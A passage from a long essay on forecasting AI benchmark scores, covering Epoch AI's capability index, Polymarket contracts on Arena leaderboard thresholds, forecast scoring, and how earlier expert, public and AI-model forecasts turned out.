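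A forecaster has to check whether the scale changed before concluding that the trend line was wrong. Epoch AI still sets its scale by the same two fixed points, but it has changed its estimation method and re-estimated the whole index. Of six older models with scores in both September and November, four rose by 0.7 to 2 points, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 153 and an older Gemini model fell by almost a point.

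Scores near the top may have moved more, since Astra's went from 166 to 169. If Fable 5.2's score also includes a 3-point rise, it would have been 170 or 171 on the September scale, which is still 2 or 3 points above the line but inside the textbook interval. Re-estimation could therefore account for about half of the miss. A direct test would be to download the whole series again, refit the line to the new scores of the 13 records, and compare Fable 5.2's score with the refitted line.

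The result is clearer evidence against the textbook interval than against the trend. If that interval were right, a score of 173, which is 3.6 standard errors above the line, should occur about once in 500 forecasts. Epoch AI's own 90% interval, which also allows for errors in the scores, ran from about 164.3 to 173.9 on 9 November, so it included 173 but not 174.

One accurate forecast is weak evidence that a trend line is reliable. A line through the six records available after GPT-5's release in August 2025 rises 14.0 points a year and predicts a score of 162.0 for Claude Fable 5, ten months later. The model scored 162.5. But the same line would have been as wrong as the 13-record line in November.

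Three models from two companies are too few to show whether the pace has changed, especially since two of the models came out in the same week. If Fable 5.2's lead over the trend line lasts and progress continues at 14.2 points a year, the record will be around 180 or 181 on 9 June 2027, after the correction for gaps between releases. If later models fall back to the trend line, it will be about 175. The chance of reaching 180 is now somewhere between unlikely and an even bet, so the June estimate of 10% to 15% looks low.

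### Corrections and their costs

The cheapest correction is a distribution with wider tails, which gives extreme results more probability. For Fable 5.2's launch day, with the same centre and standard error, the chance of a score of 173 or more depends on the shape:

| Distribution | Chance of 173 or more |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 7,000 |
| t with 11 degrees of freedom (the textbook formula) | 1 in 500 |
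| t with 3 degrees of freedom | 1 in 55 |

The last option makes the 95% interval about 45% wider, but the interval still ends at 172.4. Wider tails thus make the forecast less wrong when a surprise happens, but they don't predict the surprise. When no surprise happens, they worsen the forecast only slightly under the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1). A 5% forecast has a better expected Brier score than a 1% forecast whenever the true chance is above 3%.

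Averaging several curves guards against picking the wrong one. Before correction for gaps between releases, the line gave a 2% chance of reaching 180 by June 2027, and the quadratic gives 52%. Weighting them equally gives 27%, and doubling the line's weight gives 19%. The result depends heavily on which curves the forecaster includes. A hyperbola that reaches infinity before the deadline would give every threshold a probability near 100%. Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the curves share, such as one caused by a revised score at the end of the series.

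A forecaster can also allow for a structural break, based on how often breaks have happened before. Epoch AI's extended series shows one in four years, which suggests a chance of about 25% a year. This figure is rough because the method could find only one break. The pace rose by a factor of 1.85 at that break. The same increase in a pace of 14.2 points a year would add 12 points by the end of the year if it came on the first day, and less the later it came.

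The corrected fitted line predicts 174.9 for June 2027, so reaching 180 takes another 5.1 points. A break that speeds up the pace adds them if it comes in the first 58% of the year. The chance of reaching 180 is therefore 0.25 × 0.58 = 14.5%, plus a fraction of a percent for years without a break. Breaks can also slow the pace, as Arena's record shows, so the last row of the table assumes that half of all breaks cut the pace by the same factor.

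| Assumption for the year | Chance of 175 | Chance of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 47% | under 1% |
| 25% chance of a speed-up | 59% | 15% |
| 25% chance of a break, equally likely up or down | 48% | 8% |

Allowing for breaks in the trend matters most for thresholds far from the central forecast, because near it possible speed-ups and slowdowns largely cancel out. But the forecaster has to estimate how often breaks occur from a single event, and a forecast that always allows for a break will be too wide in years without one.

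The last correction is to use a longer history. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the long-run trend at 0.55 of its own units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Converted to the ECI scale using the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, that is about 13 points a year, with a range of 11 to 16. The 13 records alone give a range of 12.8 to 15.6, which is narrower mainly because they all come from one period. Using the longer history would have halved the forecast error in September 2024. In 2026 it would have lowered the forecast and moved it further from the result.

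Other measures of AI progress can serve as a check, but fewer of them are independent than the number of charts suggests. Costa audited the public evidence behind AI forecasts and counted 71 quantitative results from 16 sources. METR's time horizons supplied 52 of the results. By a standard measure of concentration, the evidence was as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two equally represented sources.

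## Comparing the forecast with the market price

A trend forecast uses only past scores. Traders see those scores too, but they also follow launch rumours, try new models and sometimes know things that companies have not announced. A market price can therefore contain information that the trend lacks, but in a small market it can also be badly wrong. Polymarket's 2026 contracts on the Arena score are useful for comparing the two, because several sites saved the contract prices on different dates.

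### The Arena ladder from April to July

Polymarket opened the contracts on 2 January 2026 with thresholds from 1,500 to 1,700, and later added more thresholds between 1,500 and 1,550. The 1,500 contract had paid out by late April. The April and July prices below come from *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* on Orrery, a site that republishes Polymarket's data. The mid-May prices come from a copy of Polymarket's own page, and the June prices come from Accrue. All prices are in cents per Yes share.

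| Score to reach | 25 April | Mid-May | 5 June | 24 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | – | – | – | 43 |
| 1,520 | – | – | – | 64 |
| 1,530 | – | – | – | 35 |
| 1,540 | – | – | – | 34 |
| 1,550 | 54 | 32 | 26.5 | 20 |
| 1,600 | 27 | 18 | 13 | 11 |
| 1,650 | 12 | 11 | 10.5 | 8 |
| 1,700 | 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 3 |

If DeFi Rate's figure of 1,539 for 24 November comes from the view that settles these contracts, the record had passed 1,510, 1,520 and 1,530 by then and was one point short of 1,540.

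### What the trend alone implied

On 2 January a forecaster had three useful scores: 1,404 for the leader in a Hugging Face table from about 1 March 2025, 1,480 for the leader in Cherry AI's copy from 22 June 2025, and about 1,490 for Google's leading model in late December. The record had risen 86 points in the 295 days since March, or 106 a year, but only 10 points in the 182 days since June, or 20 a year.

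Nothing available in January could show which pace would last. A simple forecast takes the midpoint, 63 points, as the expected gain and half the distance between the two rates, 43 points, as the spread. A t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the wide-tailed curve that would have softened the ECI miss, turns these into probabilities. For 1,550, which required 60 points, and 1,600, which required 110:

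1,550: (60 − 63)/43 = −0.07, a 53% chance

1,600: (110 − 63)/43 = 1.09, an 18% chance

By April the record was about 1,505. Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026), a copy of Arena's table from 11 February, lists Claude Opus 4.6's thinking version at 1,505 ± 10, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the leader at 1,503 in March. On 25 April, with 250 days left, the two rates were 88 and 30 points a year, which gives an expected gain of 40 points with a spread of 20. The same calculation for 24 July, when the record was still below 1,510, gives an expected gain of 21 points with a spread of 11. The table shows the resulting chances in percent, with the market price on the same day in brackets.

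| Score to reach | 2 January | 25 April | 24 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 85 | reached | reached |
| 1,510 | – | – | 88 (43) |
| 1,520 | – | – | 69 (64) |
| 1,530 | – | – | 36 (35) |
| 1,540 | – | – | 14 (34) |
| 1,550 | 53 | 41 (54) | 6 (20) |
| 1,600 | 18 | 4 (27) | under 1 (11) |
| 1,650 | 5 | 1 (12) | under 1 (8) |
| 1,700 | 2 | under 1 (10) | under 1 (3) |

Uncertainty in the starting score could explain the April gap at 1,550. Given the margin of error and the differences between Arena's views, the true score could have been 10 points higher or lower than 1,505. The trend forecast would then be 60% or 26%, and the price of 54 cents lies between the two. The gap at 1,600 is much harder to explain this way, because reaching 1,600 by the end of the year would have taken a pace of 139 points a year, well above even the faster of the two rates.

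Some evidence suggests that contracts on remote thresholds were even more expensive in the first months. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* lists positions in the 1,650 contract, with the average price each trader paid. One trader bought Yes at 35 cents, and another bought No at 53, which implies a Yes price of about 47. Dated prices never went above 12 cents from late April onwards, so these trades were probably earlier. The positions were only 140 and 20 shares, but both prices were far above the January trend forecast for 1,650, which was 5%.

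The trend forecast has problems too. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, lists the leader's score on 10 November 2025 as 1,452, which is 28 points below the June figure. The number may come from a different view of the leaderboard, or the leader's score may have drifted down. If Arena's revisions lowered the whole scale by 28 points, real progress in 2025 was faster than the published scores suggest, and the January chance of reaching 1,550 rises from 53% to more than 80%.

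The July forecast also looks too narrow in hindsight. It gave the record a 14% chance of reaching 1,540, and the record came within a point of that five weeks before the deadline. The two Gemini 4 launches pushed it there after months of little movement, and a forecast based on two average rates cannot allow for such a burst.

### Why a price can stray from a probability

Few people traded these contracts. By mid-May Struct had counted 378 traders and 2,663 trades, averaging about $33 a trade, and on 5 June the 24-hour volume for the whole ladder was $38. *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 Astral Codex Ten post on prediction markets, argues that the price of a contract on Iran's leadership had probably converged on the best probability existing knowledge allowed, because several thousand people had put $6 million into it. That argument gives little support to a price set by a few hundred people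 making small trades.

The July prices are inconsistent, since Yes on 1,520 cost 64 cents and Yes on 1,510 only 43, though any score that passes 1,520 also passes 1,510. In principle, Yes on 1,510 and No on 1,520 together cost 79 cents and were certain to return at least a dollar. But Orrery shows only $514 of open orders on the 1,520 contract. Spending that much on No at 36 cents, with matching Yes shares on 1,510, would have made about $300, and in practice the price would have moved after the first few shares.

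Wide spreads also let pricing errors persist. On 18 May, Yes on 1,550 stood at 29 cents, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. Orrery put a related contract, which pays if no company reaches 1,550 in 2026, at 58 cents. One of the two has to pay, so their prices should add up to about 100 cents, not 87. But the related contract had an 8-cent spread, so a buyer would have paid about 62 cents for it. If Yes on 1,550 cost 31 cents to buy, the pair cost 93 cents and earned 7 cents over seven and a half months. That is a decent return, but it shrinks quickly for anyone buying more than a few shares.

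Money tied up until the end of the year also keeps cheap contracts from falling to their true value. To push the 1,700 contract down from 10 cents in April, a trader had to buy No at 90 cents and wait 250 days for a dollar. If the trader wants a yearly return of r and T is the fraction of a year left, selling stops being worthwhile once the Yes price falls to

rT/(1 + rT)

With T = 0.685, a trader content with 4% a year stops selling at 2.7 cents, one who wants 10% at 6.4 cents, and one who wants 16% at 10 cents. Ordinary interest rates explain only about a quarter of the April price. To explain the rest, there must be traders who expect much better returns elsewhere or who don't think the profit is worth the trouble. The largest No position that Accrue lists on the 1,650 contract cost about $800 and could earn at most $161. The wait gets shorter as the deadline approaches, so the price should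 fall even without news. The 1,700 contract had fallen to 3 cents by 24 July, roughly where a trader who wants 7% a year would stop selling.

Burgi, Deng and Whelan found a favourite–longshot bias in Kalshi's records, which supports the same conclusion. The size of the bias in markets on AI leaderboards is less clear. Sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume in January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, and people bet on sports for different reasons than they bet on AI.

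Fees hardly mattered here, since Struct shows $16 in fees on $89,000 of trading. Disputes add a small risk. When someone contests the outcome of a Polymarket contract, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on it, and voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. Astral Codex Ten describes a contract on a US-Ukraine minerals deal in which holders of Yes tried to force a favourable vote when few voters were paying attention. A score on a public leaderboard leaves much less to argue about, though a dispute could still arise if Arena briefly lists a model and then removes it.

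### When a price contains news

The 1,550 price fell from 54 cents to 32 in under three weeks. About half of that drop can be explained without any news, because the trend forecast fell from 41% to 31% over the same days as the record stood still and the deadline came closer. The other half may reflect a launch. Arena added GPT-5.5 to the text leaderboard on 27 April, according to its changelog, and Anthropic still held first place at the end of the month. When a strong new model fails to take the lead, the odds of passing every higher threshold fall, and a forecast built from records alone does not account for this.

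Developers also release models in stages, which gives traders time to act before a score exists. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google offered the model to cyber defenders first, with wider access to follow, and that the model led Artificial Analysis's index by one point. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* limits the public leaderboard to generally available models. A forecaster who sees a limited release can therefore expect an Arena score soon and use other benchmarks to estimate roughly how high it will be.

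Large markets absorb this kind of news better than small ones, so the winner contracts are also worth checking. Polymarket's monthly contract on the best company drew $4.2 million in October 2026, more than 40 times what the whole threshold ladder had drawn by June. On 24 November, its price implied a 97.25% chance that Google would be leading six days later, at the end of the month. If the December contract implies a sizeable chance that OpenAI or Anthropic will lead on 31 December, a threshold forecast should rise too, because a rival would normally need to beat Google's 1,539 to take the lead.

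A large market can still give a low probability to the company that later takes the lead. In mid-August, Kalshi's contract on the best AI at the end of 2026 had drawn $8.7 million, and Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), a guide in a Brazilian sports newspaper, gives Claude 66.2%, ChatGPT 14.5% and Grok 9.4%. That left about 10% for everyone else, including Google, which took the lead six weeks later and still held it in late November. This doesn't prove that the price was wrong, since a 10% event should happen one time in ten.

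### Trading on inside information

Some people know a model's score before the market price reflects it. Arena gives developers private results for versions they haven't released, so an employee could learn days before anyone else that a model had scored 1,552. Launch dates are even easier to know in advance. The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on prediction markets with confidential information, when bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week.

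Astral Codex Ten takes the view that insider trading is bad for traders but good for people who want information, because it should only make prices more accurate. A small calculation shows how both effects arise. Suppose a trader who offers to buy and sell a contract thinks it has a 30% chance. One in ten of the people who trade with them knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, 55% of incoming orders are purchases (10% from insiders and half of the other 90%). If it isn't, 45% are. The chance of the event, given one order, is then

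after a purchase: 0.30 × 0.55/(0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.45) = 34.4%

after a sale: 0.30 × 0.45/(0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55) = 26.0%

To avoid losing money to insiders, the trader has to sell the contract for at least 34.4 cents and buy it for no more than 26.0 cents. Insider trading makes the price more accurate, since five purchases in a row would raise the estimate to 54% without any public news. But it also makes ordinary buyers pay over 4 cents too much for a contract worth 30 cents.

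That cost can eventually undo the benefit, because if ordinary traders leave over the wide spread, insiders have nobody to trade with and their information never reaches the price. The 8-cent spread in May fits this example, although low interest in the contract could produce the same spread without insiders. An insider also had little reason to use a ladder that traded $38 a day. Sudden moves in the large contracts on launches and monthly winners are more likely to contain inside information, so a forecaster should give them more weight.

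### Combining the price with the trend

One reasonable rule is to average the two forecasts in logits:

logit(combined) = w × logit(price) + (1 − w) × logit(trend forecast)

Here w is the weight on the price. A weight of one third suits a contract with a few thousand dollars of open orders, and two thirds suits one that trades millions. Orrery calls prices unreliable when open orders total less than $1,000, and w should be zero for those contracts. These weights are judgments, not estimates from data. A forecaster should raise w when the price has moved on substantial trading after a launch that the record series doesn't yet include.

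Before combining the market price with the forecast, the forecaster should take the midpoint of the current bid and ask as the price, not an old trade. For a low-priced contract, the forecaster should also subtract the few cents that are there only because traders' money is tied up until the contract settles. Any price that breaks the order of the ladder, such as the 64 cents for 1,520, should be dropped. The forecaster should then use the same w for every threshold, so that the combined chances still fall as the threshold rises.

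For 25 April, averaging the logits with a weight of one third gives 45% for 1,550, 8% for 1,600 and 2% for 1,650. A plain weighted average would give 12% for 1,600. The logit average is lower because the difference between 4% and 8% is large on the logit scale, as it is for someone buying the contract.

### A worked trade

Suppose a forecaster on 25 April wants to bet against 1,600. Yes stood at 27 cents, so the midpoint for No was 73. Assume a 4-cent spread, which makes No cost 75 cents, and a fee of 1 cent a share. Money that could earn 4% a year elsewhere costs another 2 cents over 250 days. With a combined chance of 8% for Yes, No is worth 92 cents, and the expected profit is

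92 − 75 − 1 − 2 = 14 cents a share

The trade breaks even if the true chance of reaching 1,600 is 22%. If the market's 27% is right, the buyer loses 5 cents a share on average. Orrery shows about $4,300 of open orders, so buying more than a few hundred dollars' worth would raise the price. The expected profit on 200 shares is $28.

At the 1,550 threshold, a No contract cost about 48 cents and was worth 55 cents on the combined forecast, an expected profit of about 5 cents after costs. But if the record was really 1,515 rather than 1,505, the combined chance of Yes is 58%, No is worth only 42 cents, and the expected loss is about 8 cents after costs. A forecaster should bet only if the expected profit would still be positive after a plausible error in the starting score.

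On 6 December, the 1,550 contract had 25 days left. First place had gone five months without a change until late July, and has since changed hands about once a month, most recently to Gemini 4 Carbon. That suggests roughly a one in three chance of a new leader before the contract ends. Carbon is the only recent leader that clearly beat its predecessor by 11 points or more, so perhaps a third of new leaders would do so. Multiplying the two gives 11%. Carbon's own score could also rise, but in Arena's default view it moved only from 1,526 in ITHome's mid-November table to 1,527 a week later.

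If the forecast probability is about 10%, a Yes share is worth about 10 cents and a No share about 90. With a 1-cent fee, Yes is worth buying only below about 9 cents and No only below about 89. The 10% is a rough estimate that could easily be 5% or 20%, so a careful trader would wait for lower prices than these.

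## How past forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

No single result can prove the 10% forecast for the 1,550 contract right or wrong. If the record reaches 1,550 by 31 December, a one-in-ten event may simply have happened. If it doesn't, a forecaster who said 30% will look nearly as good. Forecasters therefore test a method on many past questions, usually with the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

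The outcome is 1 or 0, and lower scores are better. The 10% forecast will score 0.01 if the contract resolves No and 0.81 if it resolves Yes. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, so anyone whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p. Small errors add little to the expected score. For example, a forecast of 20% when the true chance is 10% adds only 0.01.

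### Five Arena thresholds as an example

The 24 July trend forecasts and market prices for Arena's 2026 thresholds are a small test set. The table is based on the record staying at 1,539 until the end of the year, in which case models have passed the three lowest thresholds and will miss the other two.

| Score to reach | Outcome | Trend forecast | Brier score | Market price | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
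| 1,510 | 1 | 88% | 0.01 | 43% | 0.32 |
| 1,520 | 1 | 69% | 0.10 | 64% | 0.13 |
| 1,530 | 1 | 36% | 0.41 | 35% | 0.42 |
| 1,540 | 0 | 14% | 0.02 | 34% | 0.12 |
| 1,550 | 0 | 6% | 0.00 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.11 | | 0.21 |

The trend forecast looks about twice as good as the market's, but one release could reverse the ranking because all five questions depend on the same record. If a company releases a model in December that scores 1,552, the last two outcomes change to 1, and the averages become 0.43 for the trend and 0.39 for the market, which puts the market ahead. Another reason to discount the trend's lead is that its forecast was reconstructed after models had passed the first three thresholds.

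It takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one, even when the questions are unrelated. Suppose each event has a 75% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 75% while another always says 60%. On five independent questions, the worse forecaster gets the better score 37% of the time. The expected gap between their scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 130 questions. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting, and no contest on benchmark scores comes near 130 independent questions.

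Forecasting rankings also reward gambling when the outcomes of the questions are linked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 who forecasts US politics in 2025. They can guess who will win the presidential election and make every other forecast as if that guess were certain. Half the time the forecasts all fail, but the other half they do so well that the gambler is much more likely to top the ranking than someone who gives careful probabilities.

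Gambling can also win a benchmark forecasting contest. Suppose a fast year, in which models pass all five thresholds in the contest, is as likely as a slow year, in which they pass none. A careful forecaster gives each threshold a 50% chance and scores 0.25 either way (lower is better). A forecaster who gambles on a fast year by saying 95% scores 0.0025 if it is fast and 0.90 if it is slow, an average of 0.45. With several hundred entrants, people who gambled on the right kind of year will probably fill the top places.

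### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created the MATH test of competition mathematics, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool per benchmark.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, up from a record of 6.9%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on recognizing images altered to fool the model.

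Forecasters predicted that the top score on MATH would be 12.7% by 30 June 2022. A paper reporting a score of 50.3% came out that day. The previous record was about 7%, so if the paper had come out a day later, the forecast would have been too high. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain part of the overconfidence. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave roughly a 25% chance that MATH scores would be above 50.3% in 2026. Models reached that score in 2022.

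Forecasts made after this surprise did better. Steinhardt published his forecasts in July 2022 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). By June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6%, slightly below his median. The MMLU record was above his median but well within his range. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than Steinhardt, but Hypermind's again put almost no probability near the MMLU result. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%. He warns that these comparisons rest on two questions.

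The wording of the question also mattered. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code. This result would not have counted under the original rules, which didn't allow calculators, but commenters disagreed about whether the Metaculus version of the question had the same rule.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records in earlier contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

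The table shows the probability each group gave to AI outcomes that later occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

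If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The comparison is harsh, though, because all four events happened, so always saying 100% would have given a perfect score.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual and may have beaten the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions were about rare events or slowly changing quantities, which favours simple rules. The AI questions fit neither description, so the result supports starting from a trend but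 gives little evidence of how well a trend predicts benchmark scores.

The participants overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected companies to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide directly from the air as they actually did.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks in Metaculus questions about AI, including questions from a tournament with prize money.

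### The 2025 survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked the public to forecast five benchmark records for the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). In the middle of that period, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which immediately raised several of the records.

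Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores turned out. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the human reference solution scores 1. Cybench tests hacking skills, and OSWorld tests simple tasks on a computer. Respondents could also give an interval they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

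| Benchmark | Record at the start | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

On the four benchmarks scored as percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change from the records after o3 would have missed by 30 points. The respondents' uncertainty was also about right, since 81% of their 684 intervals contained the result. But the intervals cover only five benchmark results, so one unusual model could have changed that figure considerably.

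The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was because two errors largely cancelled out. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before o3 and about 10 points too high afterwards. Epoch AI's author also overestimated, expecting a score well above 50%, and blames this on reading too much into o3's jump from 2% to about 25%.

The forecasts for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified missed for different reasons. Some respondents thought AI companies would hold back high Cybench scores to avoid drawing attention to hacking risks. Others argued from the test's difficulty and didn't extrapolate from past scores. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected the record to keep rising until it neared saturation at around 90%, but it stopped at 81%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were the cause, but OpenAI's later audit of the benchmark makes that explanation more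 likely.

Some respondents ignored hard limits. The highest possible average on RE-Bench is about 1.82, and a few people forecast more than that.

People who ranked high in the survey could be wrong in the same direction on several benchmarks. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, came 10th but did worst on SWE-bench Verified, where he forecast too high a score. Two of his colleagues, who came 16th and 41st, did worst on RE-Bench, also because they forecast too high a score, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it later.

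Manifold and Metaculus carried some of the same questions but attracted few forecasters. In Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, the forecast for FrontierMath, from five people, was 14%, far below the result of 40.7%. Manifold's traders leaned too high. A copy of *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* shows a 59% chance of a score of 50% or more and a 12% chance of one in the 40–45% band, which contains AI Digest's result. These probabilities are undated and come from only 14 traders. A simpler Manifold question, *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, resolved Yes.

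### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published her forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence in mid-January. She expected the ECI record to reach 169 by 31 December. She started from the record at the time, Gemini 3 Pro's 154, and noted that the index had recently risen by 15.5 points a year.

Cotra's ECI forecast was too low. GPT-6 Astra matched it in September after Epoch AI revised the model's score, and Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record to 173 or 174 by November. Part of the miss comes from the starting date, since growth of 15.5 points a year from Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 gives 171 for the end of 2026. Epoch AI's re-estimation of the index may account for some of the rest. Cotra gave no range for the ECI, so it is unclear whether 173 would have surprised her.

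She also used the ECI to forecast the score on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. An ECI of 169 implied about 85%, which she lowered to perhaps 80% because progress tends to slow near the top of the scale.

She was forecasting scores on Tiers 1 to 3 of the first version of FrontierMath, where errors in the problems limited meaningful scores to about 57%, so 80% was practically out of reach. Her forecast was probably too low for the corrected problems, since GPT-6 Astra, with an ECI of 166 to 169, scored 98% on the harder Tier 4. The index gave a reasonable idea of how strong the models would be, but it could not be used to detect the errors in the test.

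Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizon became outdated sooner. Her median forecast for the longest time horizon by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, up from 4 hours 49 minutes, or 2.3 doublings in a year. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February, was about 12 hours, already 1.3 doublings above the starting point. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she writes that by early March the forecast already looked clearly too conservative. A year earlier, she had overestimated every benchmark in AI Digest's survey except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3.

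AI Futures Project also wrote in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's progress in coding had beaten its expectations. Two of the group's forecasters shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists were asked to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%, by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open,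 METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

The panel's longer-range forecasts implied slower progress than its short-range ones. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies that the record doubles about every 216 days. At that pace it would reach 8 hours in September 2027, but the experts' median date for 8 hours was 2030, and the public's was 2037. Superforecasters said 2028. Many panelists may have expected progress to slow, but the experts' two answers are hard to reconcile with any steady trend.

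Not every 2026 forecast was too low. In April, Manifold's traders gave their highest probability, 28%, to an ECI record between 170 and 175, and the record was in that range in November.

### AI models as forecasters

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues tested whether six AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, can forecast scientific advances. They used questions based on 4,760 published advances and benchmark records.

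The six language models were poor at predicting dates, with median errors ranging from 4 months too late for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 26 months too late for GPT-4o. All six were close to chance on yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen. They did better on questions about AI benchmarks, averaging 64% right.

The study also includes a "time capsule" of questions whose answers nobody knew yet. One gave the record on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, as 79.6% in April 2026 and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the six models had predicted.

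In another set of questions, the models forecast future scores. The next table gives their forecasts for October 2026 beside the April record. The last column shows the record in late 2026, from sources already discussed.

| Benchmark | Record in April 2026 | Range of the six forecasts for October | Record in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 56.8% | 59–68% | 55% (Epoch AI) |
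| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% | 68–75% | 64.7% (LLM Stats) |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 95.2–96.5% | 97% (Epoch AI) |

All six models' forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam were apparently too high. The record did not visibly rise after April, perhaps partly because newer models refused some questions or their developers reported no comparable scores. On GPQA Diamond all six forecasts were slightly too low, but the largest miss, 1.8 points, is equal to fewer than four of the test's 198 questions. So although the models tended to date advances too late, their score forecasts were not always too low.

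Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 AI advances. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. Many of the events had already happened when people took part, and although they were told to skip any they recognized, some may have remembered more than they realized. GPT-4o was an old model by then, so the comparison is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

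General forecasting contests suggest ways to improve an AI forecaster. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's tournaments for bots, reports that 86% of the winners in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts. The bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016 when their probabilities were adjusted to match how often similar forecasts had come true. That adjustment needs hundreds of resolved questions, which benchmark forecasting doesn't yet have.

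### Whether the errors lean one way

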